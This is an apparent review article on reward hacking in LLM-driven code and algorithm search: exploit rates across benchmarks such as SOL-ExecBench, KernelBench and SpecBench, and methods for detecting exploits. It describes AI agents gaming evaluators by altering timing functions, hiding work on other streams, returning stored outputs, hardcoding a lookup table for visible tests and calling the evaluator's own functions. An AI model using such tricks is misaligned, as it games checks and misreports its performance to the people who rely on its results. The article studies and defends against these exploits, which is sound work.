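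This program no longer solves the puzzle, since a devil that followed the rules would ignore the order and lie. The evaluator's original fault was scoring a correct strategy too low, which left $27 for the search to gain by manipulating the guards. The LLM's written proposal also shows that it understood what it was doing, whereas in the triangle problem it didn't know the task.

### Tests that are too narrow or too easy

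A program can also get a perfect score without exploiting anything, because the evaluator tested only some of the cases that matter. Georgiev and colleagues used a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 by 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and column stays uncovered. An easy method needs 4,048 tiles, and the best needs 2,112.

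The prompt asked for a program that works for grids of every size *n*, but the evaluator scored only perfect squares, such as 16, 25 and 36. The search found programs that use the fewest possible tiles, *n* + 2√*n* − 3, for every perfect square. One of these programs was optimal for only some of the other sizes. The best construction for perfect squares differs from the one that is best for all sizes, and the evaluator rewarded only the former, so this was not cheating. The program is good enough for the original question, since 2025 is 45², but its score does not measure how well it handles sizes that are not perfect squares, such as 2026.

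Testing only small sizes can be just as misleading. In another problem, AlphaEvolve searched for sets of *N* numbers with as few different sums and products as possible, in arithmetic modulo a prime. It found sets that did slightly better than the known rate of *N*³ᐟ² when the prime was around a billion and *N* around 30,000. Georgiev and colleagues traced most of the advantage to an effect that fades as log log *N* grows, which is so slow that *N* would need about 47 digits before log log *N* doubled. Even tests on much larger sets would probably have shown the same advantage, so only a mathematical analysis could show that it doesn't last.

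Test data can also contain clues that the real problem lacks. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for programs that reconstruct a graph from a set of unlabeled cards, each showing the graph with a different dot removed. If the evaluator makes the cards from a graph with numbered dots and keeps the numbers, a program can use them to match dots across cards. Bérczi's evaluator therefore renumbers every card at random, repeats this five times for each graph and uses the lowest of the five scores. In a version of the problem for graphs with two kinds of dots, the search still found a program that reconstructed all 1,420 test graphs.

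For planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges, an early evaluator compared cards by a short code calculated from their structure. Different graphs can have the same code, so a program could get full marks for a wrong reconstruction. For example, the standard method gives the same code to a hexagon and a pair of separate triangles, because both have six dots with two neighbors each. Bérczi replaced the codes with exact comparisons, at least for the smaller graphs, and the search found a program that solved all 896 test cases. For each problem in the study, Bérczi made about ten short runs instead of one long one, which left time to close loopholes between runs.

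One of Bérczi's perfect scores carries very little information. In a Latin square, each symbol appears once in every row and column, and a standard rule gives each square a positive or negative sign. The search looked for a way to pair positive squares with negative ones so that any squares left over would all have the same sign, which could help to prove a well-known conjecture. The best program got a perfect score at all five grid sizes. But at four of them only one test square was left over, which meets the condition automatically, and at the fifth only two were.

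### Cache programs that under-reported their memory

The problem of measuring resources arises again in algorithms for computer systems. A cache is a small, fast store for data that a computer may soon need again. When the cache is full, an eviction program decides what to remove, and good choices help the computer find the data it needs there more often. *VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027) used Claude Opus 4.5 to write eviction programs in a fifty-round evolutionary search. A simulator tested each program on ten recordings of real storage traffic.

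The simulator limits total memory but relies on each program to declare how many bytes of notes it keeps about each object. Programs declared 16 bytes and used up to 40, so the simulator let them store too many objects. With 100-byte objects, the simulator would count 116 bytes for each instead of 140, and the cache would hold about 21% more objects than it should. With 4,096-byte objects, it would hold only 0.6% more.

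The paper gives two different accounts of how common this was. Its appendix reports that all fifty programs under-declared their memory, and that partly because of this they appeared 3% to 5.1% better than a simple rule that removes the oldest object first. The main text attributes the fault to several programs, including the best one. After the researchers corrected the declarations by hand, the best program was still 1.2% to 13.66% better than the simple rule. The two ranges evidently don't measure the same thing, so they can't be compared to find how much of the gain was false. But the corrected result shows that a candidate can combine an exploit with a real improvement.

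If all fifty programs had the fault, selection did not turn a rare exploit into a common one. The search would have had no fault-free program to select, and comparing the programs with one another would not have revealed the problem. An ordinary mistake could also explain the pattern, such as the model adding notes without updating the declared number.

Dwivedula and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Claude Code, an agent that could read and edit the simulator's files. None of its ten programs used the memory loophole, but several overwrote data they were only supposed to read. One also contained a bug that released the same memory twice, which can crash a program. The faulty code never ran because the simulator has two ways to remove an object and the evaluator used only one.

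Their own system, Vulcan, takes these tasks away from the LLM. In its cache experiments, the LLM only chooses from ready-made statistics and writes a formula that uses them to rank the objects. Trusted code stores the data and keeps track of memory, so candidates don't declare anything themselves. The formula must be in a restricted language that rules out memory errors and endless loops.

Too much of this protection can keep the search from finding better programs. When the LLM could only choose among eight objects that a standard rule had preselected, its best program cut cache misses by up to 7.76%, barely more than the 7.53% from the standard rule alone. With Vulcan's less restrictive design, the search found programs with as few as half the misses of existing methods on particular kinds of traffic. The restricted language guarantees that such a program runs safely, but it doesn't guarantee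 that the program will do as well on other traffic.

### Correct answers that explain nothing

A program can produce the right output in every case and still be useless. A bijection is a rule that pairs each member of one set with exactly one member of another, and mathematicians look for bijections that reveal why two sets have the same size. In *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, Brown, He and colleagues (2025) searched for such rules with OpenEvolve, an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve. Their problems involved Dyck paths, sequences of up and down steps that start and end at ground level and never go below it.

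The evaluator ran each program on all paths of a small size. It measured what share of the target set the program reached, how many of its outputs were distinct and how many were valid, then averaged the three. Some programs listed both sets and paired their members in order. This is a perfect bijection, but it would work for any two sets of equal size, so it gives no insight into how these two are related.

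After the researchers banned such lists, another shortcut appeared in an open problem. The task was to pair paths so as to swap two of their numerical features, area and bounce. One program calculated a path's area and then searched other paths for one whose bounce was the same number. It got a nearly perfect score, although a mathematician would reject it immediately.

Brown and colleagues also had an LLM judge score each program for cheating, simplicity and insight. When the same model judged the same program several times, its scores covered the entire range, which made it hard to decide how much weight to give them. The following example applies their formula for the test score to two programs. One cheats by listing both sets, and the other is an honest attempt that reaches 8 of 14 targets with valid outputs.

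| | Test score | Judge's score | Total if the judge counts 10% | Total if the judge counts 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating program | 1.00 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Honest program, high score from the judge | 0.71 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Honest program, low score from the judge | 0.71 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

If the judge's score has a weight of 10%, the cheating program wins even when the judge detects the cheating. At 50%, the result depends on which score the honest program happens to get. Averaging repeated scores would reduce this randomness, but it wouldn't help with a cheat the judge consistently fails to detect.

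The searches solved only one of the three problems, rediscovering a known bijection after 60 rounds. On another problem with a known answer, the best program reached 13 of 14 targets, and the open problem remained unsolved. Brown and colleagues suggest using LLMs to filter out cheating programs instead of scoring every program, and having an expert regularly inspect the highest-scoring programs.

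## How often are measured gains false, and does longer search make it worse?

Researchers have measured false gains in three ways. Some count the share of submitted programs that are exploits. Others retest winning kernels under stricter conditions and report how much of the speedup remains. A third group counts how often gains on tests available to the search disappear on held-out tests.

These measures can give very different results for the same search. Suppose a system submits 100 kernels for each of ten tasks, and 2% of the kernels for each task are exploits. Because selection favors inflated scores, an exploit could still win each task, which would make every reported speedup false.

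### How many submissions are exploits?

While building their benchmark SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues had LLM agents optimize the reference programs for all 235 problems. They rejected 589 of the agents' submissions (14.5%) as exploits.

| Reason for rejection | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower numerical precision than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altered timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
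| Work hidden on another stream | 100 | 2.5% |
| Stored output returned in the timed runs | 67 | 1.6% |

The remaining 29 or so used rarer methods, such as doing the work in a background thread.

An LLM judge read the code of every submission before it ran. During the run, the evaluator also checked for extra threads, disguised outputs and replaced timing functions. People reviewed only the programs proposed as new baselines. The 14.5% therefore leaves out exploits that both the judge and the automatic checks missed, and it may include some legitimate programs.

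It also leaves out most exploits of badly designed tasks. Before settling on the final problems, Lin and colleagues ran an agent on every candidate and removed those where the agent could get a high speedup from an ambiguity in the definition. This would have removed most problems where a kernel can return a constant because the correct answer is always the same.

The submissions aren't independent, because the agents worked in rounds and each new group could start from valid programs that earlier groups had submitted. If an exploit got past the checks, later agents could copy it.

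The largest category, with 259 cases, depends on a disputed rule about precision. Without those cases, the rate would be about 8%. In *Omokage*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) treated many lower-precision programs as legitimate. They had 28 models convert 30 numerical programs to run on a GPU and calculated a speed limit for each program, assuming the original algorithm and number format. Sixty-six accepted solutions kept the algorithm but beat the limit by moving part of the work to a narrower format. All had passed a check of their results, and most recovered the lost accuracy, for example by splitting each number into a high part and a low part. Lin and colleagues also allow lower precision if the result is accurate enough, so the two groups might agree about many kernels, but the count still depends on what they consider accurate enough.

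*Omokage* also shows that a wrong program can pass its tests without exploiting anything. Of the 840 solutions, 28 passed the automatic tests but failed after another LLM agent found a bug and reproduced it by running the code. The researchers inspected every reproduced bug themselves and rejected a solution if it gave a wrong result or crashed on an input the task allowed.

### How much speedup is left after a stricter test?

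For KernelBench-Verified, Zhang and colleagues generated kernels with seven models in May 2026. When they turned on TF32 in the PyTorch baseline and added rescaled and negative inputs to the tests, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, meaning its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

The table gives geometric mean speedups under the stricter evaluation. The last column shows the share of all tasks on which a model's best kernel was correct and faster than PyTorch.

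| Model | Single operations | Short sequences | Complete networks | All tasks | Correct and faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 43% |
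| Kimi K2.6 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 41% |

No model matched PyTorch on average at any level. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on more than half of the tasks, but its slow kernels pulled its average below PyTorch's.

Most of the lost speedup was unrelated to exploits. On short sequences of operations, many of which consist mainly of matrix multiplication, the TF32 baseline cut GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs then lowered it to 0.85.

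The hidden inputs mattered more on single operations, where they lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17. The new baseline then lowered it to 0.90. A few extreme kernels can cause much of this kind of drop. In a geometric mean over about 100 tasks, removing just the ReLU kernel with its 374-fold speedup lowers 1.37 to about 1.29, more than a third of the drop caused by the hidden inputs.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the TF32 baseline cut at least one model's speedup by half or more on 59 of the 250 tasks. On 35 tasks (14%), at least one model had a kernel that passed the original tests but failed on a hidden input. The 14% is a share of tasks, not of kernels. With seven models, there were 1,750 combinations of model and task, so if only one model failed on each of the 35 tasks, the failures would amount to 2% of those combinations. These failures include numerical mistakes as well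 as exploits.

The lost speedup also depends on the number format. With 16-bit numbers, PyTorch uses the GPU's fast matrix units by default, so a kernel gains no unfair advantage by using them. In this format, GPT-5.5 averaged speedups of 1.63 on short sequences and 1.12 on complete networks, even with the hidden inputs. Its fused 16-bit program had a speedup of 1.7, but the same approach reached only 0.21 with 32-bit numbers against the TF32 baseline. The multiplication takes less of the total time in 16 bits, so savings on the other steps matter more.

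These results come from models that had five attempts per task and no feedback. More recent agents do much better. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Sol up to 100 rounds of feedback on each of KernelBench's 50 complete networks. It produced a correct kernel faster than PyTorch's default mode on 47 of them, compared with 16 for GPT-5.5 in the stricter test. Tam and colleagues' evaluator rejected forbidden code patterns and kernels that reused the reference's output. Because the two tests differed in model, number of attempts and evaluator, we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference in results.

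### Exploits among the kernels that passed

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether any exploits had passed the stricter evaluation. Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, each read 453 kernels from five of the models. All of these kernels had passed every test and beaten the TF32 baseline.

| Verdict | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Both judges flagged it | 6 |
| Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged it | 8 |
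| Only GPT-5.5 flagged it | 34 |
| Neither flagged it | 405 |

The paper at one point describes the six kernels flagged by both judges as confirmed exploits, but its manual review upheld only four. The other two were written for a fixed size, which Zhang and colleagues consider normal practice. The four include the kernel that used the wrong targets when computing a prediction error and the one that stopped multiplying once a product reached zero.

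The third came from a network that groups image features into 32 clusters. The reference scales each cluster's numbers to length 1 and then divides the combined list by its own length. If all 32 clusters have length 1, the combined list has length √32, so Gemini 3 Flash's kernel divided by √32 instead of computing the length. The result is wrong if a cluster is empty, but no cluster was empty in the tests.

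The fourth case is a kernel that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for a network that reads a sequence in 512 steps. The kernel sets the network's initial internal values to zero, whereas the reference sets them randomly. These values have almost no effect by the last step, so the output passed. The kernel was only 2% faster, and Zhang and colleagues call the case borderline.

Four out of 453 is 0.9%, but that is close to a minimum. Zhang and colleagues describe the eight kernels flagged only by Claude as incorrect simplifications whose errors happened to stay within the tolerance. Counting those as false gains raises the share to 2.6%. They regard most of the 34 flagged only by GPT-5.5 as arguable differences in unusual cases, such as undefined input values. Counting all 34 as well would raise the share to about 10%. The other 405 kernels passed both judges, but that doesn't prove they are correct.

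This rate is also a poor measure of how often models try to cheat, because the audit covered only kernels that had passed on the hidden inputs. It left out the ReLU kernel, for example, which had already failed on them.

### When an isolated gain disappears in training

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, reports much higher rates. Researchers at the startup Weco AI wrote it and later reprinted it in an appendix to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), whose main experiments are different. Some search results therefore show the workshop paper's abstract under the title *SpecBench*.

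In the workshop paper, researchers gave agents 43 KernelBench tasks, including activation functions, normalization and attention. During the search, an agent saw only how fast its kernel ran by itself. Afterward, they put the winning kernel into a complete model and measured how fast that model trained. They called the result reward hacking if the isolated kernel was faster than the original but the model trained no faster, or if the training run failed.

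The researchers also used ten problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of programming contest problems about scheduling, packing and similar tasks. For these problems, the agent saw its score on a limited set of cases, and the researchers scored the final program on the full hidden set. They counted a program as reward hacking if it improved the visible score but not the hidden one.

Three models each made three attempts at every task with each of five versions of the agent, with 100 steps per attempt. Four of the versions sometimes stopped to review their own work for signs of reward hacking. Across all five versions, 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs had a visible gain without a real one. For the version without self-review, the figures were 78.5% and 44.1%.

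| Model, without self-review | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

The ALE-Bench figures are less certain because they come from only ten problems. Gemini 3 Pro's figure, for instance, has an error range of plus or minus 19 percentage points.

### How much of this is exploitation?

The workshop paper's definition covers real exploits. The researchers mention kernels that turn off the gradient calculation needed for training and kernels that change the whole program's numerical precision. Both can make an isolated kernel look faster but later damage training.

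But the same definition also covers legitimate kernels with small gains. Suppose that a kernel becomes 10% faster and that its operation takes up 5% of the training time. Training then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.95 + 0.05/1.1) ≈ 1.005.

If the measured speedup has a random error of 1%, it will come out at 1.0 or less about a third of the time. The researchers would then record reward hacking even though the kernel is correct and faster. A kernel that gives wrong results only on the shapes used in training would also count as reward hacking, whether the model exploited the test or made a mistake. So the 73.8% measures how often a speedup measured in isolation failed to help training. The share of exploits is probably lower, but the published rates don't show by how much. Timing each kernel inside the training run and checking its gradients would separate these cases.

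The researchers describe the failures on ALE-Bench as overfitting to the visible cases. An agent can overfit without intending to cheat, by keeping whichever changes raise the score on a few examples. Changes with no real effect would improve the hidden score about half the time by chance, so a failure rate of 46.8% suggests that visible gains were a poor guide to hidden ones.

Part of a measured gain can be real even if the gain shrinks on held-out data. The AlphaEvolve search in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* had such a shortfall but still closed about half of the gap in test error between the starting design and the best possible probe. The researchers typically did a small run first to find out why held-out scores lagged, then started a larger one.

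In the main experiments of *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues asked coding agents to build 30 complete systems, from a small data parser to an operating system. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combined the same features. Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the held-out ones. When the researchers sorted the programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the parts that joined tables and grouped rows didn't share the information they needed.

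A search can still select a deliberate exploit when it finds one. In one run, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. An early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later version ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. The search selected this later version, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

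Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision without using the *SpecBench* tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that it should have rejected. The tests used in its development contained only valid programs, so they could not reveal this fault. A gap like this can therefore arise from missing tests alone, without an exploit or any search against the visible tests.

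### Does longer search make it worse?

The workshop paper reports that reward hacking on KernelBench rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The body of the paper defines each figure as the share of tasks with a speedup in the isolated test minus the share with a real speedup. The researchers think that agents find most legitimate improvements early, and that later steps increasingly select kernels that exploit the isolated test.

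That may be right, but the difference could rise just as much if gains stayed equally reliable. Suppose that two thirds of isolated speedups always disappear in training. If 40% of tasks have an isolated speedup after 10 steps, the difference is about 27 points. If 87% have one after 100 steps, it is 58 points. The difference and the number of real gains have both more than doubled, only because more searches have found a speedup. To show that longer search makes each gain less trustworthy, the researchers would need to report what share of the isolated speedups disappeared at each step.

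*SpecBench* examines this more directly, because its agents soon passed nearly all the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap between visible and held-out scores through each search. The gap never reliably closed, and for Codex and Claude Code it grew in the later steps. The worst cases also tended to become more severe.

The effect depended on how the search chose its next program. The typical gap grew both when the search explored several branches from the best program and when it kept editing the latest version. The curve was flatter when the search edited a single sequence of programs while keeping the best so far. But no method was consistently safest. The largest gap came from keeping the best so far with Codex, and from branching with OpenCode, an open-source agent.

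Longer search is most dangerous when real improvements run out before exploits do. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a cloud scheduling task on which the best genuine programs scored about 0.01, while exploits typically exceeded 0.015. Once a search on this task reaches about 0.01, legitimate changes add almost nothing, but an exploit can still raise the score by 50%. One exploit, written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, searched the running program for the evaluator's functions and used them to test solutions before choosing one.

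### Agents that exploited less as they improved

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues found a falling rate under different conditions in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (September 2026), another study from Weco AI. One AI agent repeatedly rewrote the code of a second agent that searches for better programs. The first agent proposed 99 rewrites over eight days, and the system kept seven.

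The agent being rewritten saw only visible scores while it worked. The system accepted a rewrite only if the new agent's programs did better on hidden data. Across three such experiments, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the visible score.

The researchers then tested four agents on kernels that had not been used to choose the rewrites. They used 38 pairs, each made up of a kernel and a type of network it would run in. They counted a pair as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but, in training, either crashed or kept less than half of that speedup.

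| Agent | Reward hacking rate | Pairs out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 55% | 21 |
| After rewrite 47 | 39% | 15 |
| After rewrite 85 | 32% | 12 |
| Agent developed by people | 39% | 15 |

The fall from 21 pairs to 12 is substantial, but the final agent leads the human-developed one by only three pairs. Several pairs can also share a kernel or a network, so the 38 pairs provide less evidence than 38 unrelated cases would.

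Srikanth and colleagues don't identify which rewrites caused the fall in the reward-hacking rate. The final agent's prompts remind the model that hidden data will decide its score and tell it to prefer robust solutions, which may have helped. The agent also gained a rule that penalizes unusually high scores, but the researchers replayed its searches on other benchmarks and found that the rule had never changed which program it chose. The rate may also have fallen because the later agents found fewer isolated speedups, since only a kernel with an isolated speedup can count as reward hacking.

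This result doesn't contradict the rise in the workshop paper, where the agent stayed the same while the number of steps grew. In the kernel test, every agent had 20 steps, so the rate fell because the agents changed.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The published percentages count different things and divide by different totals.

| Source | What counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | A submission rejected by a judge or an automatic check | about 4,060 submissions | 14.5% |
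| Zhang and colleagues | An exploit flagged by two judges and upheld by people | 453 fast kernels that passed stricter tests | 0.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues, KernelBench | A faster kernel that doesn't speed up training | runs on 43 tasks | 73.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, ALE-Bench | A visible gain with no hidden gain | runs on 10 problems | 46.8% |
| Srikanth and colleagues | A faster kernel that crashes or loses over half its speedup in training | 38 pairs of kernel and network | 32–55% |

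Averaging these numbers would be meaningless because the studies count different things. Zhao and colleagues could count a correct kernel as false if it is too small a part of a network to speed up training, even if it passes every check by Lin and colleagues. Lin and colleagues' rate includes every exploit they reject, even if it would never have been the fastest kernel for its problem.

The same exploit can also appear at very different rates. Hidden streams account for 2.5% of submissions to SOL-ExecBench, but they appeared in 32.8% of programs early in the training of *CUDA-L1*. *CUDA-L1*'s evaluator rewarded the exploit, and training had made it more common.

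Even the two Weco AI kernel studies aren't directly comparable, because they used different models and different definitions of reward hacking. The workshop paper reported a rate of 81% for Gemini 3 Pro after 100 steps. The later paper reported 55% after 20 steps for the original agent, which used Gemini 3 Flash. The difference between these rates is therefore not reliable further evidence that longer search does harm.

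Drops in measured speedup are also hard to combine. Lange and colleagues' average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49 because they removed flawed tasks, while GPT-5.5's fell from 1.43 to 0.88 mainly because PyTorch became faster. Neither drop can be used to calculate the share of kernels that were exploits.

The best evidence about a particular system is its own results, over several independent runs, on tests that the search never used, but these results are often missing. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 systems that use automated search to improve recommendation and ranking software. None reported how much its results on a sealed test set varied between runs, and none compared its method with a random search given the same budget.

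## How are exploits detected, and do the repairs hold?

Researchers find exploits by comparing a program's speed with what the hardware allows, running it under changed conditions, or examining its code. Each method misses some exploits and can reject legitimate programs, so evaluators usually combine several.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | What it may wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|---|
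| Physical limit | Speeds the hardware cannot reach | Exploits with plausible speeds | Correct shortcuts that avoid work |
| Changed conditions | Results that depend on run order, leftover memory or particular inputs | Errors that the new conditions don't trigger | Kernels written for one size |
| Static analysis of code | Forbidden functions, kernels that never run | The same trick written differently | Ordinary uses of a forbidden function |
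| LLM judge | Skipped or faked work, including some new exploits | Subtle errors, faulty timing | Unusual but correct code |
| Human review | Programs that defeat the purpose of the task | Subtle errors, programs nobody reads | Code the reviewer misunderstands |

### Comparing a kernel with the hardware's limit

A kernel can't finish before the GPU has moved the necessary data and done the necessary arithmetic. Take an elementwise operation, which changes each number separately, on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of 32-bit numbers. The matrix has about 16.8 million entries of 4 bytes each, or 67 MB. The kernel must read them all and write as many results, so it moves about 134 MB. Nvidia's H100 can move 3.35 TB per second to and from its main memory, so the minimum time is

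134 MB / 3.35 TB/s = 40 microseconds.

A reported time of 5 microseconds is therefore false. Even if the chip's 50 MB cache were full of usable data from an earlier run, moving the other 84 MB would still take 25 microseconds.

In other operations, arithmetic takes longer than moving data. In its guidance for KernelBench v0.1, the Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates the minimum time an H100 needs to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers. The multiplication requires 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, arithmetic operations. The H100 can do at most 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes only 0.029 milliseconds and can happen at the same time, so the minimum is 0.138 milliseconds. The lab advises a closer look even at a kernel that only just reaches this limit, because real kernels always lose some time.

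This check would have exposed GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, which had a reported 374-fold speedup, without testing its output. The input contained 1.6 billion numbers, so an H100 would need at least 3.8 milliseconds to read them and write the results. The kernel took almost no time because it returned its input unchanged.

Hari and colleagues flagged every kernel that ran more than 10% faster than its limit, but few exploits ran that fast. On their 59 problems, a kernel running at the limit would be 7.46 times as fast as PyTorch (geometric mean), so an exploit with a false speedup of 3 would pass this check on a typical problem.

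The limit also depends on the numerical precision the evaluator assumes. The H100 multiplies matrices about half as fast in TF32 as in 16-bit numbers, so the limit for the multiplication above would be about 0.28 milliseconds in TF32. A legitimate 16-bit kernel that took 0.2 milliseconds would seem to beat that limit. Hari and colleagues allowed 16-bit arithmetic, so they used the 16-bit limit, which avoids such false alarms but can miss exploits whose measured times fall between the two limits.

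A correct shortcut can also break the limit. With 32-bit numbers, the row-scaling shortcut for diagonal matrices can take as little as 40 microseconds, far below the 138 that full multiplication requires. A kernel that breaks the limit must have skipped work that was counted in the limit, but someone still has to decide whether that work was necessary.

KernelBench's code now also includes a cruder check, which by default flags any speedup above 10-fold. It would flag the real 13-fold speedup that Ouyang and colleagues found for diagonal matrices and miss a false 5-fold speedup.

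### Changing the conditions

Testing a program under changed conditions shows whether its result depends on something that should not matter. Swapping the order in which the two programs ran exposed the AI CUDA Engineer's most famous exploit, and robust-kbench varies input shapes and network weights. Each change catches only exploits that depend on the condition it alters.

Some of these tests have conflicting requirements. Wafer's repeated-run test needs identical inputs, but identical inputs let a kernel store its first answer and return it again. Using new inputs in every run prevents this, but then the evaluator can't compare the outputs with one another. A careful evaluator therefore runs both tests and checks every output against the reference.

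### Searching the code for known tricks

In January 2026, KernelBench added a static checker, which examines a program without running it. The checker searches for patterns such as wrapping a PyTorch operation or falling back to PyTorch after an error, and it separates forbidden patterns from suspicious ones. *Static Kernel Code Checker* (simonguozirui, 2025) warns that the list of patterns is incomplete and that the checker does not replace tests that run the code.

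A list of forbidden functions is hard to complete because programs can do the same thing in many ways. If the checker forbids one function, a candidate program may call it under another name. A broader ban catches more of these variants but also rejects more ordinary code.

Hari and colleagues avoided part of this problem with software that recorded the name of every kernel the GPU launched and compared it with the names used by PyTorch and Nvidia's libraries. If all the kernels came from libraries, the program had not run a new kernel, even if its code contained one. A program can still pass this check by adding a trivial kernel to a library call.

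### How reliable are LLM judges?

An LLM judge can recognize an exploit that is not on any list, but its accuracy depends heavily on the task. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark based on programming contest problems, reports that GPT-5 raised only one false alarm and had no known misses on problems with clear instructions. Several judges missed exploits on a problem with an incorrect test case. Judges will probably do worse on large programs with more complicated goals, according to the paper.

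*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) found much lower accuracy. Its test set has 517 records of coding sessions, 268 with exploits and 249 without. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the records and was told to make the exploits subtle, and three software engineers reviewed them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it saw one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several.

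These percentages are F1 scores, which account for false alarms as well as missed exploits, averaged over the two kinds of session. If the one-at-a-time test used all 517 sessions, random guessing would have scored about 50%, and a judge that called every session legitimate would have scored about 33%. The judges were worse at spotting exploits that required understanding the code's purpose than those visible in its form. The human reviewers handled both kinds of exploit well.

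Comparison probably helps because it shows the judge what ordinary work on similar tasks looks like. Judges also did better when more of the sessions in a group were legitimate. They could therefore do worse late in an evolutionary search, when most candidates may have copied the same exploit and it no longer stands out.

Hari and colleagues instead gave their judge a description of the arithmetic and data movement that each task should require. As in their review of Sakana's archive, they accepted programs with only minor faults, such as a kernel that stored network weights and would give wrong results only if someone later changed the weights in place. They rejected kernels that skipped a required step or computed only part of the output.

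The judge's verdicts affected the results substantially. With GPT-5.2, one version of the system had a geometric mean speedup of 2.85 after filtering and 5.34 without it. With the smaller GPT-5-mini, allowing programs that only called PyTorch raised the same system's speedup from 1.27 to 2.28. Those programs were valid and often useful, so removing them corrects a claim about the system's ability to write kernels, not about speed.

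### Missed exploits and rejected programs

Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when exploits are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates are exploits, and a detector catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate programs. It catches 18 exploits and flags 49 legitimate programs, so 73% of its alarms are false. It also misses two exploits, and the search can still select either as its best program if the score is high enough.

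How much harm the two errors do depends on the stage of the search. During a search, rejecting a legitimate program usually does little harm, because the model can write another. But if a detector always rejects a particular technique, the search can never use it. This kind of error affected the participant in *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, who was banned from the leaderboard because of an ordinary setting. At the end of a search, a single missed exploit can make the main result false.

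It therefore makes sense to run checks that take little compute on every candidate and heavier ones on the winners. KernelGuard, built by Baslak and colleagues, screens entries in live kernel competitions using static rules, conservative physical limits and an LLM judge. When the judge flags a new exploit with very high confidence, KernelGuard turns the finding into a static rule. Later copies then take little compute to catch, but a mistaken finding could also become a rule that keeps rejecting legitimate programs.

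A person should still read the winning program, as the Scaling Intelligence Lab strongly recommends for any high-scoring output. People can decide questions the specification leaves open, such as whether a kernel may work for only one input size. But reading is not enough. The AI CUDA Engineer's developers say they checked their top kernels before publication, yet they missed the memory exploit.

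### GSO's method and its rates

GSO is a benchmark in which AI agents try to speed up real software libraries. An attempt succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. Shetty and Jain (2025) describe GSO's method for finding exploits in these attempts.

The system gives GPT-5 the relevant tests, the expert's change to the code, the agent's change and a short set of criteria. GPT-5 judges each attempt several times, and the system takes the majority verdict. If each verdict is independently right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy when the judge is wrong more often than right. If each verdict misses an exploit 80% of the time, a majority of five catches it only 6% of the time.

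On average, GSO's judge classified 30% of all attempts as reward hacks. Correctness tests stopped less than half of these. The hacks that passed the tests made up 18% of all attempts on average, and as much as 30% for OpenAI's o3. The GSO team refined the judge's criteria by checking hundreds of detected hacks by hand. These checks can reveal false alarms, but not how many exploits the judge missed.

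The speed requirement filtered out most of the remaining hacks, leaving hacks in 1% to 5% of attempts. That can still be a large share of the successes. If 9 of a model's 100 attempts reach the target and 3 of those 9 are hacks, a third of its successes are false. After GSO penalized the hacks it had detected, o3 fell from second to sixth place on the leaderboard and Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth.

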